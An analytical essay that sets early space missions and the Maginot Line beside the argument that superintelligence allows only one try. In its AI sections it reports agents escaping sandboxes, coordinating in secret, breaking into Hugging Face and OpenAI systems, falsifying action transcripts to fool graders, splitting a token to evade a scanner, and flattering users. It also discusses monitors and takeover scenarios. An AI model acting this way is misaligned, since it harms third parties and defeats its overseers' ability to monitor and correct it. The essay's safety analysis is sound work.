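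The board was fairly confident that something had burst in the propulsion system, although it had, in the words of its chairman, Timothy Coffey, "no telemetry from the spacecraft, no hard evidence to investigate" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Its members listed about 60 possible failures and eliminated those that did not fit the sudden, lasting silence. They ruled out a random breakdown because it would have had to happen during the 14 minutes when the probe was out of contact, including the time its transmitter needed to warm up. If a random breakdown was equally likely at any point in the eleven months, the chance of that was about 1 in 34,000.

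That left the leak and three less likely causes: a faulty pressure regulator, a part shot out of an explosive valve, and a short circuit. The board called its preferred explanation "supported (but not proven)". When an Air Force laboratory mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, most tests produced no pressure surge, but one produced a surge strong enough to make steel tubing bulge. None of the tests reproduced weightlessness, which may affect how the liquids mix. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, held its own review. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* also describes oxidiser leaking past a valve as a possible cause.

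Engineers had not tested the valves for a long, cold flight because they had originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 they postponed this until the probe reached Mars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Change in Mars Observer's Flight Plan May Have Caused Its Demise* (1994), because the Viking missions had developed leaks after pressurising their tanks early. By applying this lesson from Viking, they probably caused a worse leak than the one they were trying to avoid. The valves had worked well on other spacecraft, but only in the relative warmth of orbits near Earth.

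Accounts differ on how carefully the team considered the change. The project manager, Glenn Cunningham, said with hindsight that the team had probably not analysed the new conditions enough. Peter Wilhelm, a board member, said the team had debated the change extensively.

After Mars Observer was lost, JPL tested identical valves on the ground and found within a few hundred hours that they leaked. Engineers could have run the same test before launch if they had thought of it. The board blamed the project for relying too much on equipment and procedures inherited from satellites with very different missions. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth could not have revealed the failure, since no laboratory could reproduce eleven months of weightless flight, but given the valve test, he is only partly right.

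The controllers also lacked knowledge they needed once the probe was in trouble. In September they tried to switch on a small separate radio beacon, and astronomers in the United States and Britain listened for it. The attempt could not have worked, because the controllers had already ordered the probe into a safe mode that prevented the beacon from starting. The investigators realised this only later.

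### Apollo 11 and its rehearsals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time. He thinks they usually manage this by practising in conditions close enough to the real ones, but where failure does less harm.

NASA tested most of the Apollo 11 mission on earlier flights. In December 1968, Apollo 8 carried a crew around the moon without a lander. Apollo 9 tested the lander in orbit around the Earth the following March. In May, the crew of Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and back up to the main spacecraft. By July 1969, only the final descent, the landing, the moonwalk and the take-off from the moon were new to a crew. NASA had some evidence about these steps too, because five robotic Surveyor probes had landed safely and shown that the ground would bear a lander's weight.

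The controllers rehearsed on the ground as well. In a simulation shortly before the flight, instructors set off a computer alarm that the team did not recognise, and a controller called off a landing that could have gone ahead. The team then worked out how to respond to every such alarm. When similar alarms sounded during the real descent, the controllers could quickly tell the crew to continue.

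Rehearsal helps because small risks add up over many steps. If a mission has 20 untried steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, it will succeed about 67% of the time. If rehearsals make all but three of those steps almost certain to succeed, the figure rises to 94%. Rehearsal gives this benefit only if the rehearsed step is the same as the real one, and Mars Observer's valves had earned their good record in a different task.

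Calling Apollo 11 a first try also leaves out an earlier fatal accident that NASA learned from. In January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad, and NASA redesigned the capsule. The landing was still dangerous. Neil Armstrong had to fly past a field of boulders and touched down with little fuel to spare. The engine that would lift the crew off the moon had no backup, and President Nixon's staff had drafted a speech in case the two men could not leave.

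### The Maginot Line and an opponent who adapted

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, around 1930. It had lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and had a much smaller population than Germany. The forts were supposed to stop a surprise attack, protect the industries of Alsace and Lorraine, and give the army time to mobilise. They also let fewer troops hold the border, so that France could send its best divisions into Belgium.

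Yudkowsky presents the Maginot Line as a defence that seemed sound until Germany went around it. Some historians object that the line was meant to make Germany go around it. Bret Devereaux, for example, says its purpose was to channel a German attack into the Low Countries, where the Allied armies could meet it. Germany did mostly avoid the line, and none of the largest forts had fallen when France signed an armistice in June 1940.

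The objection is correct about the forts, but the French plan as a whole still failed. It assumed that a few weak divisions could hold the sector opposite the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Belgium and Luxembourg. In 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told senators that the Ardennes would be impenetrable if the army made special preparations there. In a 1938 map exercise, General André Prételat estimated that German forces could cross the region and reach the river Meuse in 60 hours. The high command thought he was too pessimistic, but in 1940 the Germans took about 57 hours.

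France had therefore rehearsed almost exactly what happened, and its commanders disregarded the result. Apollo's controllers took their failed simulation much more seriously, though their decision was also easier. They only had to prepare for an alarm, whereas the French command would have had to move troops away from where it most expected an attack.

Germany also changed its plan, which at first put the main attack through central Belgium, where the French expected it. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of this plan came down in Belgium. The following month Hitler adopted a version of General Erich von Manstein's proposal to send the main force through the Ardennes. Historians disagree about how much the crash influenced him. In *Strange Victory* (2000), the historian Ernest May describes German war games in which an intelligence officer played the French commanders and showed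 how slowly they would probably react. Meanwhile the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, assigned one of his best reserve armies to rush towards the Netherlands.

Germany attacked on 10 May. The Allies advanced into Belgium as planned, while seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions went through the Ardennes. One group alone had about 41,000 vehicles on a few narrow roads, which caused enormous traffic jams. Allied pilots saw the columns, but their commanders did not recognise them as the main attack. The French had counted on having at least a week before any crossing of the Meuse, but German troops crossed it near Sedan on 13 May under heavy air cover. On 20 May they reached the English Channel and cut off the armies in Belgium.

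Germany also had only one try at this invasion, and several of its generals thought the plan reckless. It might have failed if Allied bombers had attacked the traffic jams in force. May argues that the Allies were at least as strong as Germany overall and could well have won. So having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. A project is much harder, though, when an opponent is looking for its weakest point. Fixing the valves would have made Mars Observer safer, because the probe had no opponent to look for another weakness. But if France had fortified the Ardennes, Germany could have chosen another route.

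### Who was left to learn

People outside each project could still learn from its failure. According to Aviation Week (1994), Coffey said that a copy of Mars Observer would probably fail too. NASA's *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996) turned the probable cause of the loss into a rule for later designers. NASA also put copies of several of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years.

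NASA then lost Mars Global Surveyor through an error much like the one that ended Viking 1. In June 2006 controllers updated the probe's antenna-pointing data but wrote the update to the wrong place in its computer's memory. Five months later the mistake caused the probe to turn a battery towards the sun, and the battery overheated. The mistake also left the antenna pointing the wrong way for emergency communication. The loss shows that an organisation can survive a failure, keep thorough records of it and still make a similar mistake 24 years later.

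The defeat of France did far more harm than the loss of any probe. During the four-year German occupation, the occupiers and the French authorities deported about 76,000 Jews from France, of whom fewer than 3,000 survived. France itself got a second chance because other countries were still fighting Germany. In 1944 their armies, with Free French forces and the resistance, drove the Germans out of most of the country.

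## AI failures since 2025 and how far they were undone

AI developers have had a second chance after every failure so far. In April 2025 OpenAI released and withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, all within five days. In July 2026 its AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended that the agents were its own. It then shut them down, and the victim rebuilt the machines the agents had broken into. But OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and agents got around the company's first corrections within days.

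### Five days of flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users noticed almost at once and posted examples online. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

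OpenAI explained the mistake the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new score reduced the influence of an older score that had kept flattery in check.

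The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it relied on the results it could measure.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the April update because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version. It is harder to judge how much of the harm was repaired, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice during those five days. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits in California claiming that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. The lawsuits concern a much longer period than the April update, and OpenAI disputes such claims. If the claims are right, restoring an older version did not help the people already harmed.

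### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as less likely to flatter users, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which, given ChatGPT's size, is hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again.

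This was entrenchment on a small scale. Nobody had to replace physical equipment to stop using GPT-4o, and a substitute was available the same day. Even so, the attachment users had formed over fifteen months delayed its withdrawal by another six. OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not declared it dangerous, so we can't infer from this episode whether the company would have given in to users if the model had posed a serious hazard.

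### Published model weights

OpenAI could restore one version of GPT-4o and later retire the model because it had never published the weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass the result on. Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025, saying that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. Before releasing gpt-oss that August, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they fell short of its threshold for high risk. It is right to test before a release that nobody can reverse, though testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

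The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawing a model after release achieves. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the model's training data came from a dataset that included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024 Runway, which had published the model, removed it from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other people already had copies, and one was soon available on the same site.

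Unlike cane toads, model weights don't spread on their own, and people lose interest in old models as better ones appear. But the developer can't end the harm by withdrawing the weights after release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face was the victim of the most serious AI failure yet made public. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents responsible were taking a test of hacking skill, and the company had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. However, the agents could all reach a server that supplied them with software, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

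Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards.

The agents' persistence mattered because many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

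OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

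The agents had already found a way to work out the correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The main dates, from the two OpenAI accounts and Hugging Face's own disclosure, are these:

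| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the software server asking other agents for a file. Others soon leave notes too. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. At about this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity. They advise that the test need not stop. |
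| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control, and take it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents set up a new message board and get back on the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
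| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts an investigation at OpenAI. Agents gain administrator control of one of its research clusters. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. It makes this public the next day. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its close relatives, and locks away their weights. |

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

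Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring, which uses AI to sort real threats from routine warnings, flagged the attack. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the records because these contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Publishing a model's weights makes it impossible to recall, but it also helped Hugging Face recover from this attack.

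One of OpenAI's teams saw agents misbehaving around 26 May, 55 days before the company realised, on 20 July, what the agents had done. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server crash in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests. This might have been enough against a simple fault, but the agents, like France's opponent, could change their route. They looked for another way through and found one within about a day.

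OpenAI also had monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

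Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions to fool the scoring program. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. These were small trials, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts.

The researchers looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say the report notes any important removals.

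### What people could undo

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding its damaged systems. A stolen key is useless once its owner cancels it, so this part of the harm was almost completely reversible.

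Repairs had to be thorough, however. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server, and used them to regain administrator control. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

Nobody could take back the copied data. The agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code, and one agent posted part of a private dataset publicly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, sets three conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person in charge must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first condition, but it doesn't stop outsiders from seeing or acting on the change.

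Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility, and put 115 of them in the least reversible class. These labels are rough, since Sufi agreed with only about half of the 148 he later reviewed with AI assistance. But he rated 67 of the actions as harder to undo than originally labeled, and only six as easier.

The irreversible harm at Hugging Face was small because the agents copied little that could hurt anyone. A similar break-in at a hospital could have permanently exposed patients' private records.

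The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the incident a significant loss of control, since the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing (Hindustan Times, *'Significant loss of control'*). The incident doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control within days at a cost it could afford. But that definition, which is based on the cost of recovery, doesn't account for the weeks agents spent acting outside OpenAI's control before its leaders knew.

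### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face's monitoring caught the agents within days, but some of the agents' other targets noticed nothing. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old test runs. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that suggest further delays within the government.

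OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it should give a warning even with only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The harm in that case was slight, but a victim that can't detect a breach depends on the developer to find it and disclose it.

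OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents promptly. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure policy, and by mid-October it had listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

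One of these reports describes an agent that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that such grading probably helped cause the Hugging Face attack, because cheating becomes more likely when it is rewarded in training.

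Searching for old incidents is expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, and Kwon said the review goes back to November 2025. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Pauses and a second escape

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores and rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

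These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

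OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an eleven-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before resuming, it cut off access to the live internet, had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the search also made some of them safer.

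Readers of an essay about the July attack asked why OpenAI had not disconnected the test machines in the first place. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents needed the connection to install software, and some tasks required browsing. After a second escape made the danger of keeping the connection plain, OpenAI managed without it. A safer way of working had apparently been available all along, as it was with petrol, although in this case the company adopted it within months.

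Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

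On 6 October an AI model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload false reports of what it had found. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that this behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure had created a new fault, much as the attempt to avoid leaks probably did on Mars Observer.

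### How reassuring is the record?

The case for reassurance is fairly strong. The agents' break-ins did limited damage, as far as anyone has reported, and OpenAI delayed valuable products because of them. Less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had cut off its training systems from the internet, begun to publish incidents and let outsiders examine its records. This was much faster than the response to leaded petrol, when regulators took half a century to start removing the lead.

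Outside pressure has grown too. In November OpenAI announced a trial that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI can still withhold material, and Apollo may study only models and periods agreed in advance. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every large developer has. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic, a main competitor, disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

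OpenAI was much better at stopping its agents than at noticing when they needed to be stopped. It learned of the most serious incident after the victim had announced it, and of many others only by searching old records. Its corrections also tended to fail. Agents got around the early July fixes within about two days, and the stricter rules introduced in August didn't prevent the escape in September. The offline training environment may last longer, but it had been in use for only a few weeks when OpenAI described it in October.

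Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that the agents put little effort into hiding from people because they were trying to deceive a scoring program. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within about six months, and she is not sure the world will get another warning shot as clear as this one. This is a personal forecast, and even if it is right, many steps separate a hidden presence from a takeover. People also disagree about whether warning shots prepare anyone for superintelligence.

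Her observation about hiding is harder to dismiss than her forecast. OpenAI took weeks to notice the agents, even though they were hardly hiding, and it could reconstruct the attack from its records only because the agents had left most of them intact. An agent that aimed to deceive its developers could have used the same access to make the break-in much harder to trace.

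## Does superintelligence allow only one try?

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers would not get a second chance after a serious failure with superintelligence, because it would kill everyone. He adds that they would have to rely on safety methods never tested on such a capable system. Most of his critics accept that some failures would be final, but think people may learn enough from weaker systems to avoid one, or may be able to avoid giving any AI that much power.

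### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its future.

Societies learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because these happen often and leave survivors. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, so people have to foresee them and accept the sacrifices needed to prevent them. One of his examples was a superintelligence that, when its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer and kills the person who asked.

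By Bostrom's definition, people have already taken an existential risk and survived. Some of those building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because people had to decide with what they knew at the time. The bomb's builders could at least make calculations from well-established physics, while nobody has comparable equations for an AI's motives.

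In June 2022 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) He accepted that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems. But he thought they could no longer learn from a bad enough mistake once a system was powerful enough to kill everyone, and that most of the danger came from this.

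He expected researchers to solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he thought a textbook from the future would let them build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He said he would accept a powerful AI even if it was not perfectly aligned, as long as it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

However, he doubted that developers could take their time. He expected five other developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one, so it would not be enough for one careful company to stop.

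Yudkowsky returned to the argument in his 2026 essay on space probes and the Maginot Line because he thought people kept misreading it. He denied, for example, that he had ever wanted researchers to solve alignment by pure theory.

### The argument in four premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to disempower humanity if it tries.
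2. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on systems that lack this ability.
3. So much changes between the weaker systems and the stronger one that methods which worked before may well fail.
4. If they fail, nobody will be able to try again.

People therefore have to succeed on the first critical try, using methods they could not fully test. But a critical try is not necessarily likely to fail. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison. The water is almost certainly safe, though. So the danger from AI depends heavily on how much changes between the systems people can safely test and the first one they cannot.

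Yudkowsky thinks a great deal will change as AI becomes more capable. A more capable AI has more options, including some its developers never considered, and a problem they fixed in a weak system may return in a strong one. Statistical guarantees do not help much, because they apply only when the new situation resembles those already sampled. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe even though it understood the gases and metals involved almost perfectly, and developers understand what happens inside their AI models far less well.

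He also argues that many problems will appear for the first time only in very capable systems. An AI can't try to deceive its developers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky suggested in 2022 that, without better information, we might guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, with half of them still to come. That guess is less gloomy now than it was then, because by 2026 OpenAI's agents were falsifying records to fool a scoring program. If the guess is right, up to half of the problems may already be available for study.

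### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to deciding whom to trust with money. Watching how someone handles ten dollars won't show whether they would steal a billion, because a dishonest person has as good a reason to return the ten dollars as an honest one. If they stole it, they would lose the chance to steal far more.

The test fails even if the borrower stays the same between the two loans, and an AI would become more capable in the meantime. Yudkowsky similarly describes a city that chooses its future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that adults are watching and will punish him, and his mind will be different when he grows up.

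A simple calculation shows when small tests are informative. Suppose a dishonest borrower gives himself away in a fraction *q* of small loans, and an honest one never looks dishonest. After *n* loans with no sign of trouble:

- odds of dishonesty = starting odds × (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the lender starts with a 50% suspicion that the borrower is dishonest and *q* is 10%, twenty clean loans reduce that suspicion to about 11%. If a dishonest borrower never slips, the suspicion stays at 50% after any number of clean loans.

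Lenders could learn more by making the borrower falsely believe that a billion dollars was within reach. AI developers can similarly stage an opportunity for a model to escape or seize power. But this works only while the model can't tell that the opportunity is staged, and more capable models will probably be harder to fool.

### How much can people learn first?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to "AGI Ruin" in 2022. He complained that Yudkowsky often confused the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from failures before it. Christiano expected experiments to teach researchers a lot about alignment, as they do in ordinary research and development.

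Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. This would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the question is whether people will learn enough. The French army, for example, learned a great deal from the First World War and still lost in 1940. One defender imagined Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Bob replies that she is overlooking how selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't tell her whether they will make enough.

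Christiano and Marks were replying to the 2022 list, which was less clear on this point than the later essay. The defenders are right that showing people can learn something does not refute Yudkowsky. But his historical examples show only that serious people sometimes learn too little, not that AI developers will. The examples could not by themselves justify his high confidence in disaster, which he bases on separate arguments about how AI systems acquire their aims.

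If a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in weak models. If it appears late, people can trust earlier models to do much of the safety research. Either way, people would be better prepared for the critical try than they are now.

This plan still has gaps. The early form of a problem may differ from the later one, so a fix for the first may not work on the second. People would also have to judge the assistants' research, which becomes harder as they hand over more of it. If developers are racing one another, they may not give the assistants enough time.

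Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expects developers to cope if alignment only requires them to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect. He compares that level of difficulty to building a steam engine. But even fairly simple technologies develop new problems as they advance. Steam pumps, such as the one Thomas Savery patented in 1698, needed no brakes. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he reportedly gave it none either, and according to one story it ran into a wall. Later engineers could add brakes, but developers might not get the chance to fix a superintelligence after its first serious failure.

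### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI bases its safety strategy on learning from earlier systems. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is why OpenAI at first held back its early language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of systems that gradually become more useful, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

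This approach, called iterative deployment, means releasing a system, watching how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next one. It also gives society time to adapt. Altman commits the company to the same approach in a 2026 statement of principles, which gave TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* its title.

Gradual progress helps only if people can react between one step and the next. Yudkowsky notes that the German army crossed into France one battalion at a time, but the French couldn't rebuild their defences before the next battalion arrived. OpenAI calls its own lessons "useful but not definitive" for future systems, and says nobody has yet proved that people can use greater intelligence to align superintelligence.

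OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a recent success for the approach. OpenAI had let staff use a new model that could work by itself for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Entrants in the public contest it was working on were asked to post results on the website GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there.

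In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later so that the scanner would not detect it. Each step could look harmless by itself, so a monitor that checked one action at a time was not enough.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

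The episode shows that developers can find and correct faults that no earlier test revealed. But the correction depended on the model being fairly open about what it was doing. The model had explained, to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. The correction also depended on the failure being one that OpenAI could tolerate.

OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers have to keep monitoring a system after they deploy it. This is sensible advice for systems that people can still switch off. But if a system could disempower humanity, the behaviour that the tests missed might be its attempt to take over, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

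### Will any AI have that much power?

Some critics doubt that people will ever face a critical try. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They expect people to hand over important decisions slowly, over decades in many industries. A system would first have to work reliably on less important tasks, and one that misunderstood its instructions would fail at those long before anyone gave it critical work.

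Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might behave well only until people trust it. They treat this as an engineering problem that developers can address during development and use, and they have a lot of confidence in monitoring and other ordinary security measures.

Slow adoption would help people notice an unreliable AI. It would help less against an AI that behaves well on purpose, because such an AI could use good behaviour in unimportant work to gain people's trust for more important work. AIs can also take power that nobody has given them, as the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face when they made themselves administrators of OpenAI's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had neglected some ordinary precautions.

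Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously but thinks people might avoid some forms of it. He uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. The first critical try comes when AIs first have such an advantage. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds:

| Decisive strategic advantage | What it means | Can people avoid it, according to Carlsmith? |
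|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs. | Plausibly, and they should try. |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so. | This is harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others. |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a group of AI agents all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating. | This is harder still, because stopping the AIs from coordinating would not be enough. |
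| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a group of AI agents all sought it over a longer period, even without coordinating. | This is easier than over a short period, because people have more time to notice and correct each case. |

Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough to defeat any single AI, so that none gains a unilateral advantage. This might work if many organisations have powerful AI and defensive technology keeps improving. It would be difficult if one AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if one developer were far ahead of the others.

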